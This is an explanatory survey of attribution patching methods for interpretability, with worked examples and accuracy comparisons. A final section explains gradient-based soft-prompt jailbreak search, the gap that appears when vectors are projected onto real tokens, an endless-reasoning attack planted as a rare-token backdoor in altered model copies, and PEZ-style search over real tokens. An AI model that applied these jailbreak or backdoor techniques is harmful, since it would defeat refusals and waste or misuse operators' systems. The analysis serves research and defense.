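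This is the same blend that Edge Pruning uses, with t = 1 − z. In a real patch, t is either 0 or 1. Attribution patching treats t as continuous only to find the slope at 0, then extends a straight line from there to predict the metric at 1. The prediction is exact if the metric is linear in t. Otherwise the error depends on how the metric curves between 0 and 1, which the slope at 0 doesn't determine.

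Nanda patches in the other direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run, so the gradient is computed on the corrupted run. The two directions can give very different estimates for the same pair of activations.

### What one backward pass replaces

Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two more forward passes. Attribution patching is therefore about 30,000 times faster. A single backward pass is enough because it computes the slope for every activation in the model.

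Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first and split only the important ones by position. For single neurons, though, even a sensible search takes a lot of computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to edges to search for circuits, a method called edge attribution patching. They took the absolute value of each edge's score, averaged it over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and kept the k edges with the highest averages.

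This search doesn't work with every metric. Conmy and colleagues, who created ACDC, recommended the KL divergence from the unmodified model, which is 0 before any patch and can never be negative. The unpatched model is therefore at the metric's minimum, where the gradient is 0, so every edge would score 0 however much removing it changed the output. Syed and colleagues use metrics that avoid this problem, such as the difference between the model's scores for two answers.

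### Flat starts and steep starts

Suppose the metric is sigmoid(a) and a patch moves a from 4 to −4. The metric falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a change of −0.964. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of 0.0177. Multiplying this slope by the change in a, −8, gives an estimate of −0.141, about a seventh of the true change.

The same curve can also produce an estimate that is too large. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 0.25, so the estimated effect of moving a from 0 to 4 is 1.0. The metric starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so a rise of 1.0 is impossible. The true change is 0.482.

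| Activation moves | True change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to −4 | −0.964 | −0.141 |
| From 8 to −8 | −0.999 | −0.005 |
| From 0 to 4 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
| From 4 to 0 | −0.482 | −0.071 |
| From −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.357 |

The estimate in the second row is worse than in the first because the curve is flatter at the starting point, even though the true effect is slightly larger. The third and fourth rows describe the same switch in opposite directions, and their estimates differ in size by a factor of 14. In the last row, the metric goes from about 0.3 to 0.7 without reaching a flat part of the curve, and the estimate is only 11% too low. Nanda expects attribution patching to work well for moderate changes like this one and badly for attention weights that start close to 0 or 1.

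### A weak fit that finds the right edges

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches in a small model that completes Python docstrings. A straight line relating the two sets of scores fit poorly, explaining 27% of the variation in one set (R² = 0.27). They conclude from the line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

That conclusion is doubtful as a general statement. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and when two sets of numbers have the same spread, the slope of the best-fitting line equals their correlation. Random errors alone would therefore produce a slope of about 0.531, without any general tendency to overestimate.

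The evidence for single edges is better. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the largest estimate and moved its activation from clean to corrupted in small steps. The effect rose steeply at first and then leveled off, so the linear estimate was too large, as in the third row of the table. Other edges with unusually large estimates showed the same pattern.

Yet edge attribution patching recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though ACDC makes real replacements. On the third task, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence. Syed and colleagues measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. This area depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same for the true effects as for estimates that were all twice the true effect,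 or its square.

The order also doesn't need to be right everywhere. On IOI, the scores of circuit edges tended to be further from zero than those of other edges, and only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. An estimate can be off by a factor of two and still fall on the correct side of such a threshold.

ACDC can also miss the right circuit despite using real replacements, because it tests the edges one at a time in a fixed order. Researchers found the known circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues point out that these circuits are imperfect too. Real replacements still helped in their experiments, where running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

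### Two ways to miss an important component

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, which are components with a large true effect but a small estimated one. They found two common causes in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from this and earlier positions, and a softmax turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid of that key's match score. The example with the move from 4 to −4 then describes a head that gives one token 98% of its attention before the patch and 2% after. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, many of the missed components were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot.

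AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, computes this step exactly. It calculates the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, it would compute the full change of −0.964 in the attention weight, then multiply it by the gradient through the rest of the model. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

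The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.80, for a total of 0.20. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, giving −1.00, the estimated total is 0 and the component appears to have no effect.

To address this problem, AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect of 1.00. If the example came from a 12-layer model in which only one layer carried the indirect effect, the average would be about 0.09, which is still too low, but the component would no longer look irrelevant. The correction takes an extra backward pass for every layer.

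The evidence for cancellation is thinner than the evidence for saturation. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that the correction recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its estimate must have failed in another way. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, and averaging over many of them made the correction less useful. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that case.

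### Large activations and the first layer

In Nanda's experiments on IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching gave good estimates for attention heads but poor ones for the residual stream, which is the sum of all earlier outputs. Much of the error comes from layer normalization, which rescales this sum to a fixed size before each component uses it.

If a patch changes a two-entry activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1), rescaling to length 1 leaves both vectors unchanged. But at (1, 0), rescaling undoes any slight shrinking of the first entry. The slope for that entry is therefore 0, and the linear estimate is (1, 1), which adds the new information without removing the old. If the metric is the second entry minus the first, the true change is 2 and the estimated change is 1. A single head adds only a small part of the sum, so replacing its output barely changes the length and the problem mostly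 disappears.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair and compares estimates with real patches on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. The repair improved the match most for the residual stream and MLP outputs, and less for attention outputs. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the original estimates and real patches was only 0.006 for MLP outputs.

One large error can ruin a correlation, so the low MLP figure doesn't necessarily mean that every MLP estimate is useless. Nanda found that the estimates were bad for the first MLP block in GPT-2 small but fine for the other layers' outputs. That block works much like an extension of the token embeddings. It represents separate words, so there is little reason for the values between two words to lie on a straight line.

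### Two robot controllers

A recent check comes from robotics. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied where a written instruction affects movement in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions, for example by using synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the attention output of layers in the part of each model that generates movements. The metric was the model's error in predicting the demonstrated movement.

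Wulff and Cangelosi ran real patches on some of the layers and compared them with the estimates. The Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order:

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

None of the π0.5 correlations is statistically significant. The estimates could replace most of the real patches in GR00T N1.7, but they don't even rank the layers usefully in π0.5, so the defense that worked for the docstring model fails there.

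The worst errors in π0.5 were estimates with the wrong sign. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Restoring the original activation clearly reduced the model's error, but the gradient predicted a tiny increase. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation as the cause. Saturation alone explains why the estimates are so small, but not why their sign is wrong, because on a sigmoid the estimate always has the same sign as the true effect. A wrong sign requires a curve that changes direction, such as a − a². Its slope at a = 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of moving a from 0 to 2 is 2, but the true effect is −2.

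It isn't clear why the two models differ so much. GR00T N1.7 reads the instruction through separate attention layers, while π0.5 shares its attention with the model that processes images and text, but the models also differ in other ways. Two models are too few to tell which result is typical. The results do show that a good match in one model doesn't guarantee a good match in another, even when both do the same job.

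### When a good ranking is enough

Nanda presents attribution patching as a tool for exploration. The researcher picks the components with the largest estimated effects and then checks them with real patches. Kramár and colleagues recommend the same use and call the second step verification. The estimates only have to be accurate enough to put the important components on the shortlist, because the real patches then give the exact values.

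Many errors then do no harm. A common scale factor leaves the order unchanged. A wrong sign doesn't matter if the researcher ranks by absolute size, because the real patch shows the true sign. An overestimate wastes one run, unless there are so many that they fill the shortlist. Some overestimates are useful. Nanda found that the gradient can make a backup head in GPT-2 small look important even though patching it has little overall effect.

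Unlike an overestimate, an underestimate can go uncorrected, because nobody checks a component that isn't on the shortlist. Suppose three components have the changes in the first, third and last rows of the sigmoid table, and there is time for two real patches. The estimates are 0.141, 1.000 and 0.357 in absolute size, so the researcher tests the second and third components. Their true effects turn out to be 0.482 and 0.401, which corrects the overestimate of 1.000. The first component has an effect of 0.964, twice the larger of those two, but it isn't tested, and any later step that works only with the shortlist, such as ACDC or mask training, can't recover it.

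Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. This is true when two components back each other up, as in the OR gate, but not when attention is saturated, because activation patching then measures the full effect and only the gradient misses it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared rankings of attention heads by estimated and true effect in several models. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so about 68% to 86% of pairs were in the right order. That would be mediocre if the whole ranking mattered, but screening depends mainly on the top, where the estimates did better. On IOI in GPT-2, the 20 heads with the largest estimates included 95% of the 20 with the largest true effects.

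Attribution patching still misjudged head 4.11, a known part of the IOI circuit. The head has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a shortlist would need at least 27 heads to include it.

The size of the errors also depends on the task. On IOI, across five models from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang report an average error of 15% to 22% of the range of true effects for the five components with the largest true effects. On factual recall, it was 42% to 69%. The two tasks used different corruptions, a swapped name for IOI and a random token for factual recall, so part of the difference may come from the prompts.

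Checking estimates with real patches seems to work well for neurons. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, they ran 256 real patches per layer, mostly on the neurons with the largest estimates, and found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

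Getting accurate values for every neuron takes far more work on some tasks than on others. To bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect by verification alone, Zhang and colleagues needed 32 real patches per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual recall. Using more prompts doesn't always help. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and their errors tended to have the same sign across prompts, so averaging doesn't cancel them out.

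A researcher can also estimate the effects of components left off the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with the largest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed component, for example with 99% confidence. The test uses real patches, so a flat slope doesn't affect its result. It assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which isn't true of components that back each other up.

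## Corrections and warning signs for attribution patching

Attribution patching uses only the slope of the metric at the start of a patch. The slope can change before the patch is complete, and the rate of that change is the curvature. Zhang and Wang use curvature to correct estimates and to flag doubtful ones. Other methods alter the gradient or run a few real patches to measure attribution patching's errors.

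### The missing curvature

Let δ be the change that a patch makes to a component's activation. Zhang and Wang split the error, meaning the true effect minus the estimate, into two parts:

error = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation's entries, and δᵀHδ measures curvature in the direction of the patch. Adding the curvature term to the first-order estimate gives a second-order estimate. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size, so it matters little for small patches. Computing the curvature term doesn't require the whole Hessian, because a second backward pass through the gradient gives Hδ directly.

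In the sigmoid example, where the activation moves from 4 to −4, the slope alone predicts a change of −0.141. The curvature term adds −0.545, because the curve gets steeper as the activation falls. The total, −0.686, is much closer to the true −0.964. For the earlier quadratic, a − a², adding the correction of −4 to the estimate of 2 gives exactly the true effect, −2.

Most of the metric's curvature comes from the downstream layers that process the patched activation, so it can't be estimated from the patched part alone, for example from a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that in three model families, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, with almost no correlation between the two (0.04). Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

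This limits local repairs such as AtP\*, which recomputes the attention softmax. For neurons in Pythia-410M, AtP\* lowered the median error only from 35.2% to 33.8%, while the full curvature term lowered it to 11.7%.

### When more steps help

A long patch can also be split into equal steps. The researcher computes a new slope and curvature at the start of each step and adds up the predicted changes. For the sigmoid this gives:

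| Method | Estimated change | Distance from −0.964 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope only | −0.141 | 0.823 |
| One second-order step | −0.686 | 0.278 |
| Two steps | −1.207 | 0.243 |
| Four steps | −0.989 | 0.025 |

Two steps are hardly better than one, and they predict an impossible fall of more than 1. The second step starts at 0, where the sigmoid is steepest and its curvature is zero, so it predicts a steady fall of 1.0. The curve actually flattens over that stretch and falls by only 0.482. With four steps, no single step covers as much bending. The theoretical upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, but the actual error may not fall steadily until the steps are small compared with the bends in the curve.

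Zhang and Wang tested fourteen pairs of model and task. For the five attention heads with the largest effects, the slope alone gave average errors from 7.4% to 68.7% of the range of true effects. One second-order step lowered the error in thirteen pairs and more than doubled it in the other. These are six of the pairs:

| Model and task | Slope only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, year comparison | 7.4% | 0.6% | not run |
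| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In Pythia-410M on IOI, a single step overshot because the patches were too large. Five steps fixed the overshoot but left most of the original error.

The factual recall results are harder to explain. Averaging ten slopes along each head's own path still left an error of 63.9% in Pythia-410M, even though this method becomes exact as the number of slopes grows. On IOI in the same model, going from 10 slopes to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Either the metric bends very sharply over short stretches, or the estimates differ from the real patches for some reason other than curvature. The straight-line approximation may therefore account for only a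 small part of the errors on factual recall.

### A warning that needs no real patch

The curvature term can also show which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score that compares it with the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|estimate|)

Despite the name, a high score means low reliability. At a score of 0.1, the correction would change the estimate by 10%. At 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel it. Above 1, it could reverse the estimate's sign.

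Head 4.11 in GPT-2 ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate. Its warning score of 1.32 correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. One second-order step raises the estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but the true effect is 0.765, so the correction recovers only about 40% of the missing effect.

The warning also produces many false alarms. Zhang and Wang checked 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M and counted an error above 50% as large. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of the large errors, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had large errors. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had large errors, compared with only about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore good evidence that an estimate is usable, but a high score is only a reason to check the estimate.

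The threshold doesn't carry over well between samples. In another set of components from the same model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of them, and correcting just those lowered the median error by 10%. On IOI in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the compute.

The sigmoid shows how the score can fail:

| Activation moves | True change | Slope only | Reliability score | After one second-order step |
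|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to −4 | −0.964 | −0.141 | 3.86 | −0.686 |
| From 8 to −8 | −0.999 | −0.005 | 7.99 | −0.048 |
| From 0 to 4 | 0.482 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| From −0.85 to 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.357 | 0.34 | 0.478 |

For the move from 8 to −8, the warning is correct but the correction recovers less than 5% of the effect. The move from 0 to 4 gets a perfect score because the curvature is zero at the starting point, even though the estimate is twice the true change. In the last row, the score is just above the threshold, and the correction turns an 11% underestimate into a 19% overestimate.

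### What the user still pays

Zhang and Wang found that the second-order correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt instead of 0.8. The added time is small for screening thousands of components, but only if one shared computation corrects them all. Correcting a single component separately takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while actually patching it takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer.

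The shared computation also mixes in interactions between components. Let t₁ and t₂ measure how far a patch has replaced the two components of an OR gate, from 0 to 1:

output = 1 − t₁·t₂

Replacing either component alone has no effect, and each component's own curvature is zero. But the product Hδ, computed for both changes at once, gives each component a correction of −½. These corrections add up to −1, the true effect of replacing both, but neither correctly predicts the effect of replacing one component alone.

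After applying the correction, the user has better estimates on most tasks and a list of doubtful estimates. Checking the doubtful ones still requires real patches. If the score flags 40% of the components, checking every flagged one saves only 60% of the work of patching everything.

### Averaging slopes between two prompts

Integrated gradients avoids second derivatives by averaging the slope at several points along the path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to explain which inputs matter to a network. Li and Janson use the same calculus to train masks.

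When the sigmoid's input moves from 0 to 4, the case the reliability score missed, using only the slope at the starting point gives an estimated change of 1.000. Using five evenly spaced slopes, including the one at the starting point, gives 0.574. Using five slopes at the midpoints of equal intervals gives 0.482, which matches the true change to three decimals. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints for this reason. With midpoints, the error falls with the square of the number of points instead of in proportion to it, without requiring any more slopes.

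Doing this separately for each component is too slow to be useful. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so computing ten slopes per head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching each head directly would take only 1,024 forward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing the slopes would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which reduces the computation by using the same model runs to score every edge. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. Each edge's score is the change in its activation times its average slope over the blends. With five blends, this takes about five times the gradient computation of ordinary edge attribution patching, however many edges the model has. The blends are soft prompts, so where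 the two prompts contain different names, the model may receive a vector halfway between them that matches neither name.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that EAP-IG mainly corrects underestimates that occur when the metric's slope is near zero at the starting point. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the divergence's slope is generally not zero on the blends of clean and corrupted inputs. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG produced circuits at least as faithful as those from ordinary edge attribution patching. Circuits built from real single-edge patches were still better on some tasks.

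EAP-IG moves all activations together, so using more blends doesn't bring an edge's score closer to the effect of patching that edge alone. In the OR gate, each component's slope is the negative of the other's t, which averages −½ as both go from 0 to 1. EAP-IG therefore gives each component a score of −½, the same as the shared curvature computation gives.

Mueller and colleagues explain that a variant that blends activations instead of embeddings has to repeat the process for each layer, so it needs more compute in deeper models. It did worse than the embedding version on IOI in Gemma-2, with a circuit performance ratio (CPR) of 2.07 against 3.20, but better on the easier set of school science questions, with 1.70 against 1.53.

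### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP), by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method passes a network's output backward by fixed rules. The rules treat some nonlinear steps as linear; for layer normalization, RelP holds the rescaling factor constant.

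In the earlier example, where a patch changes (1, 0) to (0, 1), the ordinary estimate is 1 instead of 2. Treating the factor as constant gives exactly 2, but only because both vectors have the same length. If the patch led to (0, 3), the true effect would still be 2, but RelP's rule would predict 4.

RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. Across three kinds of activation in eight models, its estimates correlated better with the effects of real patches than attribution patching's did in 23 of 24 comparisons. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The exception was attention in GPT-2 Small, where it fell from 0.979 to 0.962.

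In Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. Users also have to choose rules that suit each architecture. Scaling every estimate by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged, so the estimated effects could be the wrong size even when the correlation is 0.99. A separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M used circuits built from sparse features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from the activations. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

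Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, go further with a method called GIM. It deliberately estimates what happens when several interacting parts change together. Its main target is an OR gate inside attention. The slope of the output with respect to the attention score at position j is

slope = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ·(gⱼ − gₖ)

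where sₖ is the attention weight at position k and gₖ is how strongly the output depends on that weight. If two positions carry the same information, their g values are equal and their terms cancel.

Suppose three positions have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 reduces the output by only 0.003, because attention shifts to the other high-scoring position. Lowering both reduces it by 0.33. The slope for each high score is 0.0017, which predicts a reduction of 0.008. GIM recomputes the attention weights at temperature 2 in the backward pass, which makes them more even. The slope becomes 0.019 and the predicted reduction 0.095. This is about 29 times the actual effect of lowering one score, but much closer to half the effect of lowering both.

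GIM also holds the layer normalization factor constant and halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. For example, suppose the same input produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Removing the input lowers the product by 180, but the gradient-based estimate is 360 because it includes 180 through the query and another 180 through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. If a component affects only the query, the original gradient is already right and halving makes it too small. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the division is too coarse in such cases.

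### Better circuits from worse estimates

GIM takes about as much compute as ordinary edge attribution patching but finds circuits with much higher CPR. Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching across the models and tasks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The circuit-model distance is nearly the same for all three, at 0.07 for GIM and EAP-IG and 0.08 for ordinary edge attribution patching. GIM's circuits therefore favor the right answer more strongly without matching the model's behavior much more closely.

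For single heads, GIM is usually worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang found that it significantly raised the error on the five largest effects in 12 of 13 comparisons. On IOI in GPT-2, the error rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. But GIM lowered the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%.

The two results are compatible because a circuit test removes most of the model at once. In the OR gate, really patching either component alone has zero effect. A researcher who builds a circuit from these exact values drops both components, and the output collapses. An estimate of −½ for each component is wrong about the effect of patching it alone, but it keeps both in the circuit. GIM's estimates are useful for choosing a circuit, but they don't predict the effect of disabling a single head.

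Isolated estimates can still produce good circuits. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, circuits from real single-edge patches had a CPR of 1.21, compared with 2.02 for GIM. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction approximates the same isolated effects but reached 1.76, so the low score for real patches is probably partly due to using fewer examples. On both circuit scores, the multi-step correction beat ordinary edge attribution patching and EAP-IG in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2, where the correction's CPR was 2.15 and EAP-IG's was 3.29.

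### Learning the error from a few real patches

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to correct estimates without further gradient computation. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, runs real patches on 64 neurons spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest. It then shifts the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error and runs 192 more real patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

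They timed the alternatives on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Error here means the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Real patches on the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One second-order step on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order steps on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
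| Eight averaged slopes on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP, 256 real patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Real patches on all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Five second-order steps on 256 neurons took longer than running real patches on all 14,336. The gradient corrections also left the other 14,080 estimates unchanged, so even perfect values for the chosen 256 would not have helped much. In a separate timing, one second-order computation took as long as about 15 real patches, partly because the patches ran 16 at a time and the second-order computations ran one by one.

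The shift has to be calculated from a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error on IOI was 1.93 times the error from verification alone. Adding the same shift to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron improves the values of those estimates more than their ranking.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 real patches on attention heads over 50 prompts and used each head's average error to correct its estimated average effect on new prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no real patches on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there may not have been typical.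 Where the correction helps, they project that it saves more computation than it uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

A correction learned under one condition can fail under another within the same model. In the robot controller π0.5, the estimates with the wrong sign appeared when Wulff and Cangelosi reversed directions in the instruction. For the other changes, the estimates matched the effects of real patches fairly well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones. A single shift for the whole model would fit neither pattern, so the real patches used for calibration need to cover different layers and different changes to the prompt.

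## Soft prompts in jailbreak search: when the attack has no text

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer harmful requests it normally refuses. One way to search for jailbreaks automatically is to feed the model vectors that don't have to match any token, and follow the gradient toward values that make it comply. These searches succeed very often, sometimes on every request. But many deployed models accept only text, so an attacker can't enter the vectors.

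The discretization gap partly measures what a soft prompt's success implies about a text-only model. Here, the gap is the change in the attack's success when projection replaces each vector with the embedding of the nearest real token.

### Real tokens are isolated points

Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, represents each token as a vector of 3,584 numbers. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so each position in a text input can hold only one of about 256,000 vectors. No text produces the vectors between them.

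An attacker who can use any vector has far more options than one who must choose a token. Choosing one of 256,000 tokens conveys about 18 bits, while a vector of 3,584 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds 57,344 bits. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which compares defenses against jailbreaks, also describes the attacker's power in bits. Its tests limited how many entries of each vector the attacker could change, because unrestricted attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" and so could not show which defense was better.

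An optimized vector usually lies far from every real token, because small changes to many entries add up. Changing all 3,584 entries by 0.01 each moves the vector by about 0.6, roughly 60 times as far as changing one entry by that amount. Unless the objective penalizes distance from real tokens, nothing keeps the vector near one.

A one-dimensional example shows how projection can break an attack. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, at 0 and 1, and an attack works anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The optimizer settles at 0.4, where the attack still works if it is shifted by up to 0.1 in either direction. The nearest token is at 0, so projection shifts the attack by 0.4, well outside the range where it works.

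### A loss that returns to its starting level

This happened in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025), which attacked models that write out their reasoning before answering. The goal was to make the models reason endlessly, wasting the operator's computing power, rather than to elicit harmful content. In a first test on 50 math questions, putting a single optimized vector in front of each question made the model R1-Llama hit the length limit on all 50, compared with 2% normally.

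Projecting the vector to the nearest token made the attack useless. The loss typically returned to its level before optimization. Zhang and colleagues explain that the projection error is often larger than the attack can tolerate.

To check this, they trained two successful vectors from different starting points and measured the loss along the line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector tolerated small changes. After projection, the loss was high along the whole line, including at both ends.

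They also tried to make the vectors more tolerant by adding random noise during training. Training worked even with noise about ten times as large as the usual spread of the model's embedding values, but the attack still failed after projection. Projecting at intervals during training didn't help either. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps didn't shrink.

The noise result suggests that distance is only part of the explanation. In thousands of dimensions, a random shift is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it barely changes a vector along the few directions that an attack may depend on. The shift to the nearest token isn't random and may cancel the vector's components along those directions. The attack could then still work after a long random shift but fail after a shorter one to a real token. Training with noise may also have pushed the vectors further from the tokens,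 increasing the projection error.

A textual attack may still exist even if the soft prompt fails after projection. R1-Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and projection tries only the one nearest to the vector. Rounding the three masks of 0.4 likewise missed the correct two-edge circuit.

The deadlock study ultimately changed the model instead of the attack, storing the optimized vector as the embedding of a rarely used token so that typing this token triggers the endless reasoning. The reported 100% success rate is for altered copies of four models. This result shows the danger of downloading a model from an untrusted source, but not that text can trigger the behavior in the original models.

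### Vectors that project to the original request

An attack can also stay so close to real text that projection removes it. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, April 2026) reports attacks that succeeded on four models but that projection turned back into exactly the original prompt.

If projecting the soft prompt onto tokens leaves only the plain harmful request, the search has found no textual attack. The model responds to the projected prompt just as it did to the request before the search. The projected attack therefore has a success rate of zero if the model refuses the plain request, and no attack was needed if the model answers it. A report that gives only the soft prompt's success rate omits this comparison with the plain request.

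Other work suggests that the result is not a coincidence. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* also found that successful unrestricted attacks had almost the same length and direction as the embeddings they started from. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), a study of how models learn new tasks, describes changes to embeddings that substantially altered the model's representations but left the nearest tokens unchanged.

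Projection maps each vector to the token with the nearest embedding, so every token has a region of vectors that project to it. A text prompt can use only one point in that region, the token's own embedding, and the model may behave very differently at other points.

*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that for any text, some soft prompt projects to that text and yet solves an unrelated task almost as well as the best soft prompt does. If so, we can learn little about what a soft prompt does from its nearest tokens, and one that projects to harmless text may still be harmful.

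### Keeping the search on real tokens

Later methods test real tokens during the search, so the final prompt has already been run as text. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out that rounding a finished soft prompt strongly degrades it. At every step, their method, PEZ, projects the prompt onto the nearest real tokens, computes the loss on those tokens, and applies the resulting update to a continuous copy of the prompt. They borrowed this approach, which is the same idea as the straight-through estimator, from the training of networks with binary weights.

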